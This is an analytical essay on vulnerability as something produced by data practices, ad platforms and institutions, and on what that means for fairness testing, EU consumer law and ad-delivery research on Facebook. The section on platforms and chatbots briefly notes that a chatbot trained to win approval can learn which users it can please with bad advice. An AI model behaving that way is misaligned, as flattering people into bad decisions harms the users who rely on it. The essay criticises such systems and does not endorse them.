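# Vulnerability as a product of data practices and platforms, and what this means for fair machine learning

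## What does it mean to say that vulnerability is produced?

Vulnerability is openness to harm that could happen but hasn't yet, as Malgieri and Niklas explain in *Vulnerable data subjects* (2020). Legislators, research ethics boards and people who test software for bias have usually dealt with it by identifying vulnerable groups, such as children, disabled people and members of minorities. A growing number of philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists find this incomplete because, they argue, data collection, the design of online platforms and the routines of institutions create or worsen much of people's vulnerability. If they are right, fairness tests that compare groups may miss much of what goes wrong.

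Suppose a woman loses her job and owes four months' rent. She searches for help with arrears and reads a page about bankruptcy, and over the following week she sees many advertisements on her phone for short-term, high-interest loans. She takes one, and the repayments push her further behind. Regulators worry about this practice. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission consults on Digital Fairness Act* (2025), a law firm's summary of a public consultation, lists targeted advertising that exploits "financial challenges" among the problems the Commission raised.

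On one description, the woman's vulnerability is the debt she already had. The remedy is to recognise people in debt as needing protection, perhaps through a warning on the advertisement or a stricter credit check. On another description, the debt had left her open to harm from her landlord and her bank, and the advertising system then exposed her to lenders she had never heard of. It inferred from her searches that she was short of money and used that inference when she was likely to accept a loan. The remedy is then to change the system.

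Both descriptions fit the same events. If she had no debt, advertisers would have much less to exploit. She would still owe the rent without the targeting, but nobody would have used that fact to sell her a worse debt. The descriptions differ in which part they hold fixed, and anyone who concentrates on the debt is taking the advertising system as given.

### Data subjects, arrangements and groups

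In European data protection law, the woman is a *data subject*, the person the data is about. The advertisements reached her through a *sociotechnical arrangement*, meaning a technical system together with the people, rules, incentives and institutions through which it operates. Here it includes the model that predicts who needs money, the lender's marketing staff, the price the lender pays for each click, the platform's advertising policy and the credit rules that permit the loan. Even if the model stayed the same, a change to any of the other parts could change what she sees.

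A *vulnerable group* is a set of people whom a law, a guideline or an ethics board identifies as more exposed to harm than others, or less able to resist it. Malgieri and Niklas give racial minorities, asylum seekers and people with disabilities as typical examples. *Whose Side are Ethics Codes On?* (Washington and Kuo, 2020), a study of 15 ethics codes for data work, defines a vulnerable population as a group that has suffered systematic disenfranchisement or is marginal now. People in debt do not fit easily into this way of thinking, because they move in and out of debt and many of them have nothing else in common.

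*Fair machine learning* is the branch of computer science that tries to find and reduce unjust differences in how statistical models treat people. A tester usually sorts the people a model has made decisions about into groups by a *protected attribute*, a characteristic such as sex or ethnicity by which the law forbids discrimination. The tester then checks whether some figure is similar across the groups, such as how many people got the loan or how many the model wrongly turned down. The groups exist before the test begins. For the loan advertisements, a tester might check whether women see them more often than men. A system could pass such a test if it found people in arrears equally well, whatever their sex or ethnicity, and sold them all the same ruinous loan. Some work in the field is broader. *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (2026) defines fairness as equitable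 treatment across the whole process, including office procedures and inconsistent human judgements. It also describes a feedback loop in which a model's outputs influence people, whose responses then feed into the data for later stages.

### Three views of where vulnerability lies

Lawmakers have mostly taken the *attribute view*, which treats vulnerability as a property of certain people or groups who can be listed in advance. *Making Vulnerability* (Tseng, 2025) gives American examples, including the stricter rules on collecting data from children under 13 and the defence that contract law offers to people with mental disabilities. The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a central part of its consumer law, ties consumer vulnerability to "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". Debt is not on that list, though *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy* (Helberger,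 Sax and colleagues, 2022) reports that legal scholars disagree about whether the list is exhaustive.

Traders and judges can both read a list of vulnerable groups, and some categories are easy to check, since a date of birth settles whether someone is a child. But *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a proposal for governing humanlike AI systems, points out that every addition to such a list has a justification and that the list has no natural end. People can also become vulnerable within a few months, after a diagnosis or a lost job. Tseng gives the example of a 2013 study by the marketing firm PHD, which claimed that women tend to feel less attractive on Monday mornings and advised advertisers to reach them then, at their "prime vulnerability moments". A statute is unlikely to list women on Monday mornings as a vulnerable group, but an advertiser could still target them at that time.

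The *universal view* drops the list and holds that everyone is vulnerable, because everyone has a body and depends on other people. This idea owes much to the legal theorist Martha Fineman. Helberger and colleagues apply it to online markets, using the term *digital vulnerability* for the susceptibility of all users to the power that data and interface design give sellers and platforms. Their argument relies on what marketing researchers call a persuasion profile, an estimate of which kinds of influence work best on a particular person. Sellers can build one for anybody. Helberger and colleagues argue that a company with such profiles already leaves its customers open to manipulation, even if it has not yet used the profiles.

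One objection is that some people stand to lose far more than others. The indebted woman's comfortable neighbour has a persuasion profile too, but a foolish purchase would only irritate him for an evening. Helberger and colleagues anticipate this objection and deny that everyone is vulnerable to the same degree or in the same way. They also quote the political theorist Alyson Cole, who complains that the universal concept has become so broad that it obscures the needs of specific groups. The blog Transformative Private Law adds that in debates about the digital economy, "vulnerability" is often a loose umbrella term that gives little guidance to anyone who has to interpret or enforce a legal rule.

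On the *production view*, arrangements create vulnerability or worsen it, so they are the first thing to examine. Tseng writes of "imposed vulnerability", which arises when unjust social arrangements make people so dependent on others that their choices are no longer their own. On Tseng's account, platforms impose it because their operators decide what can count as data and which options users have. Helberger and colleagues partly share this view. They call vulnerability universal, but add that some market structures make consumers vulnerable, and that a seller can treat a customer's vulnerability as a design goal and optimise for it. These claims are compatible, because everyone can be open to harm while some arrangements make that harm more likely. Unlike a list of who is vulnerable, the production view requires a comparison with how things would have gone under a different arrangement,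 which nobody can observe directly.

Applied to the loan advertisements, the views send people to look in different places.

| View | What a designer looks at first | What a regulator looks at first |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute | Whether the user belongs to a listed group, and which safeguards then apply | Whether the list covers people in debt, and whether the lender aimed at them |
| Universal | The default settings and persuasive techniques that every user meets | The rules for all loan advertising, whoever sees it |
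| Production | What the system infers about money trouble, and what it earns from the inference | How the platform and the lender find people in arrears, and what happens to those people afterwards |

### The thesis of the FAccT 2026 paper

Martinez Pandiani, Streefkerk and colleagues (2026) presented a version of the production view in *From Vulnerable Data Subjects to Vulnerabilizing Data Practices*, a paper at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. They started from a journalist's request to use computer vision to count children in commercial family videos, and from their worry that the counting would expose the children again.

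The paper claims that sociotechnical arrangements make a vulnerability everyone shares more dangerous for some people. It calls this process *precarization*, a term from the philosopher Judith Butler, and concludes that these arrangements "actively manufacture" "the precarization of vulnerability". A *vulnerabilizing practice* is a data practice that has this effect on the people whose data it uses. This claim is easier to defend than the one the title might suggest, that data practices create vulnerability where there was none. The paper accepts that every living being can come to harm, and that some people start from a worse position, partly for bodily reasons, such as a child's smallness and dependence, and partly because of economic and technological structures, prejudice and past inequality.

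Anyone can lose money on a bad loan, but the same loan is much more dangerous for a person in arrears. Targeted advertising adds to the danger by bringing the loan to the people who can least afford it. The advertising system is responsible only for this added danger. The arrears also have social causes, including wages, rents and credit rules, but a critic of the advertising system need not blame it for them.

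The paper's wording varies slightly. At one point Martinez Pandiani and colleagues ask how data practices "produce or amplify vulnerability", and "produce" alone would be a more radical claim. "Amplify" fits their argument better, because if vulnerability is universal, nobody starts without it. Data practices can still create new routes to harm. No lender could use a file of guesses about the woman's finances to reach her until somebody compiled one. The file exposed her to a new danger, although she was already vulnerable.

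Martinez Pandiani and colleagues treat traits such as sexuality or migrant status as signs of social processes that make harm more likely. Belonging to a group is therefore still evidence of danger, but not its source. They address their argument to well-meaning data scientists, including themselves, and mostly set aside platforms and parents. Their support for it is conceptual and draws on a single project, which they halted before running the models on the videos. They did not measure harm to anyone. They can show where in such a project a technical choice might make someone's position worse, but other evidence is needed to establish how often this happens and how badly.

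### What changes in practice

If the woman's vulnerability is her debt, then she and whoever looks after people in her position have to do much of the adjusting. She has to declare her circumstances, take advice and learn to ignore the advertisements. But if the targeting makes her position worse, the platform has to stop selling the inference or the lender has to stop buying it.

The European Commission had to choose between these approaches in its proposed Digital Fairness Act, published on 11 November 2026. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 12 would forbid advertising based on profiling if the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor, or if the trader uses the special categories of data that European law protects most closely, such as data on health or ethnic origin. Financial information is not one of those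 categories, although Martinez Pandiani and colleagues note that the European Data Protection Board counts it as sensitive in a looser sense. The preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment included a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities. Article 12 does not include that ban, so it seems not to cover a lender who targets an adult based only on inferred debt.

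A different article might help her. The proposal rewrites the definition of the vulnerable consumer to include a "specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment", and four months of unpaid rent could well qualify. But the inquiry would then turn to the state of her judgment, so the definition still treats vulnerability as an attribute of the consumer, even though it covers more circumstances. Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on the text.

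The choice of view also affects what people measure. Those who take the attribute view count the members of a group and compare how they fare with how others fare, while those who take the production view compare how the same people would fare under a different design. For the loan advertisements, the production view requires finding out how much more often people in arrears see expensive offers, what they end up paying, and whether they do worse than people with similar debts who weren't targeted. The platform and the lender hold most of the records needed to find this out, while the woman has only her phone and a loan agreement.

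This is why the burden of proof is disputed. In a policy brief on the Digital Fairness Act, DSA Observatory (2026) argues for reversing it because unfair practices may be hidden in the architecture of a digital service. BEUC, the umbrella body for European consumer organisations, proposes a more limited rule in its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), under which a business would have to prove that it complied with the law only after consumers signal possible misconduct. Either rule would spare the woman from reconstructing a targeting system she has never seen. Either could also be unfair to the lender if the law were vague, because a company cannot disprove that it "exploited vulnerability" until someone has defined the phrase. A reversed burden is easier to justify when the rule names a practice, such as targeting loan advertisements at people inferred to be in arrears,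 because the company's own records can then show whether it did this.

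## Where does the idea come from, and which version of it is defensible?

The ideas behind the production view are older than targeted advertising. They come from medical research ethics, legal theory, feminist philosophy, disaster studies and the disability movement, and scholars of digital markets have only recently combined them. The ideas are not all compatible. Some writers in these fields think vulnerability is the same for everybody, while others think it can change within a week. A few of their sentences, taken literally, imply that a newborn is vulnerable only because of the society around it.

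### The lists in research ethics

In 1972 Americans learned that their Public Health Service had withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis for forty years to study the disease. Congress set up a commission on research with human subjects, which produced the Belmont Report of 1978. According to Lindholm, Karjalainen and Launis in *Chasing 'vulnerability' across six decades of the Declaration of Helsinki* (2025), it was the first research guideline to mention vulnerability. The commission named racial minorities, poor people, the very sick and people in institutions as vulnerable.

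Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera (2026), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, read the Belmont Report as treating vulnerability as a fixed attribute of groups. That reading is slightly unfair. The commission worried that researchers kept choosing these groups because they were close at hand and easy to manipulate. Prisoners were at risk partly because a laboratory could find hundreds of them in one building, so their vulnerability depended in part on how prisons and laboratories operated.

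Later guidelines kept the lists but often dropped the explanation. *Vulnerability in research ethics* (2025), a systematic review of policy documents, found only ten that attempt to define vulnerability, and twenty that label people as vulnerable without giving any reason. Carol Levine and colleagues had criticized such lists in 2004, arguing that guidelines named so many groups that the word had lost its force. They also argued, as *Situating Vulnerability* summarizes it, that using a list to decide who gets protection restricts people who don't need it and misses people who fit no category. For example, a pregnant cardiologist would face extra safeguards in many trials, while a healthy man who is reluctant to refuse when his own doctor recruits him might get none.

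The first kind of error can do lasting damage. Researchers long excluded children, pregnant women and older people from trials to protect them, and Lindholm and colleagues link this practice to the shortage of suitable treatments for the same people. The World Medical Association has gradually changed its Declaration of Helsinki, the best-known code for medical research, in response to such criticism. The 2000 revision named five vulnerable groups, and the 2013 revision named none. Since 2024 the declaration has described people who may be in "a situation of more vulnerability" because of fixed, contextual or changing factors, and it requires researchers to weigh the harm of excluding them.

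Categories can still be useful. *Vulnerability in Research*, a guide for ethics boards, quotes an American presidential commission's view that they work best when all members of a group are vulnerable for the same reason. The commission's example is children, because even mature children have not fully developed the capacity to decide for themselves. Levine and colleagues also wanted to keep the legal protections that some individuals already had, while focusing more on research design.

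### Luna's layers

The Argentine bioethicist Florencia Luna proposed replacing the lists in 2009 under the slogan "layers, not labels". In an example that *Vulnerability in the Context of Migration* takes from her, a woman acquires a layer of vulnerability if she lives in a country that limits women's reproductive rights, another if she is poor and another if she cannot read, but she is not vulnerable simply because she is a woman. A wealthy, educated woman in the same country has only the first layer. If parliament removes the limits on reproductive rights, both women lose that layer, but the poor woman keeps the one that comes from poverty.

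*Identifying and evaluating layers of vulnerability* (Luna, 2019) turns the metaphor of layers into a procedure in which an ethics committee first identifies the layers and then ranks them. Each layer is a disposition, meaning it leads to harm only under certain conditions, as sugar dissolves only when it gets wet. The committee therefore has to look for the conditions that would trigger it. Luna gives special weight to layers that trigger others, which she calls cascades. She says researchers should avoid making a layer worse, remove it if they can and otherwise reduce it.

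For the woman in rent arrears, having no savings would be one layer of vulnerability and renting her home another. Neither did her much harm until she lost her job. The expensive loan starts a cascade, because each repayment makes the next month's rent harder to pay.

Luna's idea of layers can identify vulnerable people whom a list of vulnerable groups would miss. Road safety researchers use the category "vulnerable road user" for pedestrians, cyclists and others not enclosed by a vehicle, who made up about a fifth of American road deaths in 2021. Mukherjee and colleagues apply Luna's idea to drivers of vehicles that steer and brake by themselves but need constant supervision. These drivers are legally responsible for a system whose workings they cannot see, and they usually have no training in how to supervise it. They need not have any physical or mental weakness, and their position did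 not exist until carmakers sold such systems. The older category is still useful because pedestrians lack the physical protection that people in a car have.

Researchers in Indonesia, Nepal and Vietnam had trouble identifying the more vulnerable people in each community when recruiting during the pandemic. They asked local informants, but according to *Exploring layers of vulnerability during COVID-19* (2026), they often ended up with a list of groups, which may have left out people who were vulnerable for other reasons. Assessing people individually takes time. A committee can spend an afternoon on one research protocol, but a lender with a million applicants can get to know each of them only by collecting more data about them.

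### The shared body and the question of who counts

Luna describes layers of vulnerability that come and go, but Martha Fineman is more interested in the vulnerability underneath them, which she called "universal and constant, inherent in the human condition" in *The Vulnerable Subject* (2008). She offered this view as an alternative to American equality law, under which courts look for discrimination against a defined group and seldom examine institutions that serve everyone badly.

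Fineman (2021) sets out the argument in full in *Universality, Vulnerability, and Collective Responsibility*. People's bodies change over a lifetime, for better as well as for worse, so a child's capacity to learn is as much a part of its vulnerability as its tendency to fall ill. Because of these changes, people depend on families, schools, hospitals and employers all their lives. These institutions supply what she calls resilience, the ability to adapt and recover, which nobody is born with. Since nobody can opt out of this dependence, she argues, the state has a duty to see that the institutions work justly. She bases this duty on bodily dependence rather than consent, and therefore rejects theories that base the state on a social contract.

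If vulnerability is constant, however, nothing can add to it. In the 2008 essay, which Helberger and colleagues quote, Fineman still allowed that vulnerabilities differ in size from one person to another. She now rejects the idea that people are more or less vulnerable, and says instead that their dependence and resilience vary. In these later terms, the advertising system reduces the indebted woman's resilience, or lets a lender profit from how little of it she has, but it does not make her more vulnerable. Supporters of the production view would describe the same events, so they and Fineman disagree mainly about a word. But the difference explains how writers can cite her both for and against the claim that platforms produce vulnerability.

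Judith Butler also starts from the body but is more concerned with whose injuries other people notice. In *Precarious Life* (2004), a book of essays on the aftermath of 11 September 2001, Butler describes how a San Francisco newspaper turned down obituaries for two Palestinian families whom Israeli soldiers had killed. Butler argues that anyone can be wounded, but other people give a person's vulnerability moral weight only once they recognise it, and social norms govern whom they recognise. Butler later distinguished *precariousness*, the exposure that all living beings share, from *precarity*, the greater exposure of people whom political and economic arrangements leave without support. The *precarization* that Martinez Pandiani and colleagues describe is the process that leads from precariousness to precarity.

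A child can starve without anyone noticing, so recognition does not create the danger. Recognition affects who gets help, and in data work it also depends on what somebody chose to record.

### Three sources of vulnerability

The philosophers Catriona Mackenzie, Wendy Rogers and Susan Dodds tried to fit the shared condition and the special cases into one scheme, which sorts vulnerability by its source. *Inherent* vulnerability comes from having a body and needing other people. *Situational* vulnerability comes from circumstances such as poverty, bereavement or a storm, and may last days or decades. *Pathogenic* vulnerability arises when a measure meant to reduce vulnerability causes it or makes it worse. The trials that excluded pregnant women for their own safety are an example, because doctors then had to prescribe drugs to them with little evidence about the effects.

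Mackenzie and colleagues also separate *dispositional* vulnerability, which could become serious, from *occurrent* vulnerability, which already is. In their example, quoted by Helberger and colleagues, all fertile women are dispositionally vulnerable to life-threatening complications in childbirth. Whether a particular pregnant woman is occurrently vulnerable to them depends on her health and medical history, but also on her income, where she lives and whether she can get medical care. Mackenzie and colleagues accept that her body and her circumstances both contribute to her vulnerability, and in a passage quoted in *Supporting the development of critical data literacies in higher education* they deny that the inherent and situational types are "categorically distinct".

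Luna rejects taxonomies like this one as practical tools. *Investigating assumptions of vulnerability* gives as a reason that an ethics committee using a typology may tick the boxes and overlook everything else. The types are still useful for working out where a danger came from. The pathogenic type is especially useful, because nobody would find it by making a list of groups.

### Earthquakes and staircases

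In 1976 an earthquake killed more than 22,000 people in Guatemala. Most of them lived in fragile houses in the highlands or on the steep sides of ravines in the capital, while the city's wealthier districts had far fewer losses. In the same year Phil O'Keefe, Ken Westgate and Ben Wisner published *Taking the Naturalness out of Natural Disasters*, and Wisner and other colleagues later developed its argument in the textbook *At Risk*. They argue that a disaster happens when a hazard, such as an earthquake, meets unsafe conditions, such as badly built houses. Those conditions result from pressures like rapid urban growth, which in turn stem from root causes such as the distribution of land and political power.

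They summarise this as risk = hazard × vulnerability. The formula is more a way of thinking than a calculation, since researchers have no agreed unit for vulnerability, but multiplying the factors means that there is no disaster if either is zero. Wisner and colleagues could therefore blame landowners and governments for many of the deaths without claiming that anybody had caused the earthquake. Disaster researchers have since had their own argument about labels, and *From labelling weakness to liberatory praxis* (von Meding and Chmutina, 2024) contributed a new theory of vulnerability to it.

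Disabled activists in Britain made a similar argument in the same years. In 1976 the Union of the Physically Impaired Against Segregation distinguished impairment, such as paralysed legs, from disability, which it attributed to a society that builds stairs without ramps. The sociologist Mike Oliver later named this the social model of disability. It gave activists a reason to demand accessible buildings and legal rights instead of charity. Critics such as the sociologist Tom Shakespeare object that a ramp does not relieve pain or fatigue. Defenders reply that the model was only about disability, not impairment, but in saying so they concede that part of the difficulty lies in the body.

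Digital markets differ from earthquakes and inaccessible buildings because firms can deliberately target vulnerable people for profit. For example, a lender may pay to advertise to people in arrears because it expects to make money from them. No one chooses where an earthquake strikes, and architects rarely profit from people who cannot climb their stairs.

### Digital vulnerability

Helberger and colleagues draw on most of these traditions. They start from the philosopher Joel Anderson's definition that a person is vulnerable to the extent that she cannot prevent events that would undermine what is important to her. By this definition, her vulnerability depends on how much power other people have over her. In a digital market, the relevant power is the seller's ability to affect her decisions in ways she cannot prevent and would not accept on reflection. Helberger and colleagues argue that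 this power has three features.

They call digital vulnerability *architectural* because it comes from the design of the places where people shop, play and talk. Shopkeepers arrange their shelves to sell more, but the owner of an app can also watch each customer, change the layout at any moment and show different people different versions. The owner can use A/B testing, which means running two versions at once, to find out which sells more, and then test the better one against a new version. The owner does not need to know which human weakness the better version exploits.

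Their example is Pokémon Go, a free phone game in which players walk around to catch virtual creatures. Its developer, Niantic, earned money from small purchases such as incubators for hatching eggs. It could change which creatures hatched, see how incubator sales responded, and then offer a popular creature for a limited time with a bulk discount.

Digital vulnerability is *relational* because it grows with the relationship between a customer and a company. The longer people use a service, the more the company learns about them and the harder it becomes for them to leave. People give health apps intimate data because they trust the apps to help them. A company can test which features make users trust it, whether or not it deserves their trust. Helberger and colleagues call one possible end point a situational monopoly, in which competitors exist but the customer is in practice captive.

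Both features rely on data, which is why Helberger and colleagues also call digital vulnerability *data-driven*. They argue that a lack of privacy lets sellers find out what works on whom, though they do not equate it with vulnerability. The process can also reinforce itself, because a platform can use what it knows about its users to design the consent screen that asks them for more data.

They conclude that consumer law should start from the design of digital markets rather than the weaknesses of particular customers. In their view, persuasion profiling becomes unfair only when a seller uses a person's susceptibility to distort a decision. They would leave the seller's intention out of the legal test, because a design can distort decisions even if its makers did not intend it to.

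The argument is clearer about sellers' ability to exploit people than about how often they succeed. The Pokémon Go example describes what a developer can do with its data but gives no figure for what players spent as a result. Helberger and colleagues also go too far when they write that few consumers enter the digital marketplace already vulnerable, a claim the rest of the article does not depend on. Many people are in debt, ill or as young as thirteen when they open an app.

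The focus on sellers leaves out other people who do harm online. After the boxer Imane Khelif beat Angela Carini at the 2024 Olympics, Khelif received a wave of transphobic and sexist abuse. An essay on the blog Transformative Private Law uses the case to argue that platform users are exposed to one another as well as to companies, and owe one another a duty of care. The people who abused Khelif were not selling her anything, so a theory about sellers and consumers does not cover her situation. Anderson's definition does, because she could not prevent the abuse.

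### Three versions of the production view

These writers support claims of very different strength. Suppose a bank moves large transfers from the counter to a phone app, where they take one tap. The invented figures below give the chance that a customer will lose savings to fraud within a year.

| Customer | Transfers at the counter | Transfers on the phone |
|---|---|---|
| Without dementia | 1 in 100 | 2 in 100 |
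| With dementia | 2 in 100 | 12 in 100 |

On the strongest version of the production view, arrangements create all vulnerability. Dementia would then matter only because some arrangement makes it matter, and a good enough bank could make the two rows equal. Helberger and colleagues come close to this view when they write that "vulnerabilities are the product of digital consumer markets".

Infants are a counterexample to the strong version, because no institution created their need for milk. A newborn who gets none dies within days, whether in a city or on a desert island. A defender could reply that leaving a baby unfed is itself a social arrangement, and in a city that may be a fair point about who is to blame. But if the absence of help counts as producing the need for help, no case could count against the thesis, and we could no longer use it to distinguish a harmful bank from a harmless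 one.

The weakest version of the idea is that arrangements merely reveal vulnerability people already had. The two columns would then be the same, and the app would only make it easier to see which customers were at risk. Some cases fit this description. A memory test, for example, can detect dementia without causing it. But the consequences depend on who learns the result. If a doctor tells the patient's daughter, she can arrange help. If a data broker sells the patient's name to a telephone fraudster, the patient is in more danger than before, although her brain has not changed. Vulnerability depends on a person's circumstances as well as on the person, just as a key's power to open a door depends on the lock. Revealing a weakness leaves the danger unchanged only if nobody acts on the information, and people who pay for such information usually intend to act on it.

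In the version in between, arrangements and personal traits interact, so the effect of each depends on the other. In the table, moving to the phone adds one percentage point of risk for a customer without dementia and ten for a customer with it. The customers at lowest and highest risk differ by eleven points. One point comes from the phone alone, one from dementia alone, and nine from the two together. Nobody can divide those nine between the illness and the bank, just as nobody can say how much of a field's area comes from its length and how much from its width.

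Interaction also explains the infant's vulnerability. The infant's need for food is bodily, but the danger it faces depends on whether its parents can take time off work and whether there is a clinic nearby. Fineman gives a similar account of infancy, in which the baby depends on a family that depends on employers and the health system. The disaster formula has the same structure, as does the claim by Martinez Pandiani and colleagues that data practices amplify a vulnerability everyone shares.

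This is the defensible version, provided it names a particular harm and arrangement. Some harms hardly depend on arrangements. A person in the last stage of a fatal illness will die of it however her bank and hospital are run. For other harms, we have to measure whether the arrangement makes a difference. If a real bank found that its customers with dementia lost no more to fraud through its app than at the counter, the app would not have made them more vulnerable to fraud.

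The fact that a customer's dementia interacts with her bank's arrangements does not by itself show which to examine first. One practical reason to start with the bank is that it can delay large transfers next month, while nobody can reverse the illness by then. There is also a moral reason, since the bank chose to introduce the app and may save money by it, while the customer did not choose to become ill. These reasons are weaker in other cases, such as when a customer is at risk only because the app is new to her. An hour's lesson may then help her more than a redesign that makes the app slower for everyone.

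### Objections to the idea

Cole finds the universal idea too broad to serve specific groups and wants to reframe vulnerability "as a claim about injustice", a phrase Helberger and colleagues quote with approval. Fineman replies that she does not oppose specific remedies for specific wrongs, including damages and affirmative action. She objects only to calling the victims vulnerable, as if other people were not. She also doubts that ending discrimination achieves much if it only gives people equal access to an unjust institution.

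Her example is the pandemic, when the groups described as vulnerable grew from older people to those with existing illnesses and then to racial and ethnic minorities, until together they made up nearly the whole American population. Anyone left over could feel free to ignore the advice about masks and distancing. The argument works well for public warnings but less well for vaccines. When doses were scarce, somebody had to go first, and knowing that everyone is vulnerable didn't help decide who that should be.

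The interaction version is less open to Cole's objection, because it allows for the same system endangering some people far more than others, but it does not answer the objection completely. A regulator who studied only the design of a loan advertisement might never discover that most of the people it ruined were single mothers. To find that out, someone would have to sort those people into categories and count them.

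Calling people vulnerable can also make it easier to overrule them. *Situating Vulnerability* warns that the label gives others a reason to disregard what a person says she needs. *Investigating assumptions of vulnerability* examines the exclusion of psychiatric inpatients from genetic research in low- and middle-income countries. A blanket exclusion rules out even patients who understand the study and would like to take part, without anyone asking them.

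A supporter of the production view can reply that its rules restrict the seller and leave the customer free. The woman in arrears may still borrow, but lenders may not search for people in her position. This reply works when a rule removes a pressure and keeps the option. If the rule bans the loan, the legislator has decided for every borrower, including someone who knows exactly what the loan costs and has no cheaper way to repair the car she drives to work. A rule about arrangements can then be more paternalistic than a list of vulnerable groups, because it applies to everybody.

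The legal scholar Raphaël Gellert has the opposite worry, that the digital version of the idea is too modest. In an essay on Transformative Private Law, he notes that the European Commission's 2024 review of consumer law treats loss of autonomy and mental strain as problems for competition, price transparency and trust in the market. On that view, the remedy is a more efficient market, in which companies can go on extracting value from people. Gellert would rather consider contracts in their social context and consumers together with the people they depend on, though he is unsure what legal concept would result.

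This criticism fits the Commission better than it fits Helberger and colleagues, who call it futile to empower users unless regulators also deal with the power of platforms, and who want to open up closed systems and abolish data monopolies. But their concept is mainly about distorted decisions, and a person can be harmed without making one. Suppose the woman in arrears sees no targeted advertising, compares every loan on the market and takes the same ruinous one because nobody will lend to her on better terms. Her decision is sound, but she still falls further behind. Her vulnerability may well have social causes, but changing the advertising system would not reduce it.

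## How do platforms, chatbots and scoring systems make people more vulnerable?

Researchers have described in some detail four ways that systems can add to the danger some people face. An advertising system can learn who responds to an offer and show those people more of it. A chatbot trained to win approval can learn which users it can please with bad advice. A scoring system can rate poor families as riskier because public agencies keep more records on them. And a system's decisions can determine which data the next version learns from. In each case, the evidence that exposure leads to injury is weaker than the evidence for the earlier steps.

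### Advertising that follows the response

Two parties decide who sees an advertisement on Facebook. The advertiser does the *targeting*, which sets who is eligible to see it. The platform does the *delivery*, which means picking the people who actually see it from among those eligible. Whenever a space opens on somebody's screen, the platform holds an auction. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the rule for scoring the entries:

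total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the platform's prediction of how likely a user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as clicking on an ad. Suppose a lender and a shoe shop each bid $2 for a click, and their ads are of equal quality. The woman in rent arrears has clicked on loan ads before, so the system predicts a 4% chance that she will click on the lender's ad and a 1% chance that she will click on the shop's. The lender's ad is then worth eight cents in the auction and the shop's two cents, so she sees the loan ad. Her financially comfortable neighbour has a 0.5% chance of clicking on the loan ad, so he sees the shoe ad. This happens even though the lender never asked to reach people in debt and nobody told the system that she was in debt. If she clicks, the system will probably predict a higher chance next time.

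The same steps could exploit an illness. *Against Algorithmic Exploitation of Human Vulnerabilities* (Strümke, Slavkovik and Stachl, 2023) describes a depressed user who spends longer than other people on posts about hopelessness. A system built to increase engagement treats this as an interest and supplies more such posts, just as it would supply taco recipes to someone who lingers over tacos. Unlike the recipes, the posts may do harm by making the depression worse. The paper bases this argument on a review of earlier research, not on tests of a commercial system. It also acknowledges that models built to detect mental illness from online behaviour have often failed on new groups of people. That is a good reason not to use them for diagnosis, but an engagement system only needs a pattern of behaviour that predicts the next click.

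In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) were the first to isolate by experiment the platform's part in deciding who sees an ad. They spent over $8,500 on hundreds of Facebook ads, varying the content while targeting the same people. In the most extreme cases, their ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, their ads for supermarket cashiers reached an audience that was 85% female, and their ads for taxi companies reached an audience that was 75% Black. Budget also affected who saw an ad. Men made up over 55% of the audience for an ad run on a very low budget and under 45% when the same ad had a high budget, presumably because other advertisers were bidding more for women.

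The researchers then ran ads with pictures so transparent that people saw only a white square, although software could still read the images. Facebook delivered the ads differently depending on the hidden picture. Viewers couldn't have been reacting to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software had probably classified the pictures and predicted who would like them.

That experiment was about people who miss out on useful ads, and its results hold only for the ads the team bought. *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* (Ali, Goetzen and colleagues, 2023) examines who receives harmful ones. The researchers paid American users to install a browser extension that recorded the ads in their Facebook feeds for three months. The 132 people who stayed active supplied over 83,000 ads, and the researchers and two assistants sorted 32,587 of the collected ads by hand.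 The study classes four kinds of ads as problematic, all of which participants disliked more than ordinary ads: deceptive offers, clickbait, products that Facebook's rules appear to forbid, and sensitive subjects such as loans, gambling and weight loss.

Problematic ads made up 12% of the ads the average participant saw, but some people saw far more of them than others. Just 36 participants saw 80% of the deceptive ads, while the same share of ordinary ads was spread across 60 participants. People born before 1980 saw more problematic ads than younger people of the same sex, ethnicity and education.

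Advertisers were partly responsible, because those who placed deceptive ads and clickbait included older people in their target age ranges more often than sellers of ordinary goods did. But for about a fifth of all the ads, the advertiser kept the default audience of every adult in the United States, some 267 million people, so Facebook alone chose who saw them. The differences below are in percentage points, either of all the ads a person saw or of only the untargeted ones.

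| Group and type of ad | All ads | Ads the advertiser did not target |
|---|---|---|
| Older participants, all problematic ads | +5.1 | +7.7 |
| Older participants, deceptive ads | +1.1 | +1.1, within the margin of error |
| Black participants, clickbait | +1.3 | +1.1, within the margin of error |
| Hispanic participants, deceptive ads | +0.5, within the margin of error | +2.8 |

The first row is good evidence that the platform's own choices expose older people to more bad ads. However, most of the gap among untargeted ads is clickbait, which wastes people's time more often than it loses them money. The panel was too small to tell whether there is a gap for outright deception. The study also concludes that Black participants saw more clickbait only because advertisers targeted them, but the two estimates are almost the same, and the second may have missed statistical significance only because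 it is based on fewer ads.

The study has other limits. The extension worked only on desktop computers, and only 44 of the participants were in the older group. The researchers did not know the advertisers' budgets, and did not report who clicked on what or whether anyone lost money. Older people may have seen more clickbait because they had clicked on more of it, which would be the mechanism in question, or because Facebook predicted from their age that they would. Advertisers of financial products, which included high-interest loans, had typically set wider audiences than sellers of ordinary goods, leaving Facebook more choice over who saw their ads. But the researchers compared people by age, sex, ethnicity and education, and did not ask whether they were in debt, so the study cannot show whether people like the indebted woman saw more of these ads.

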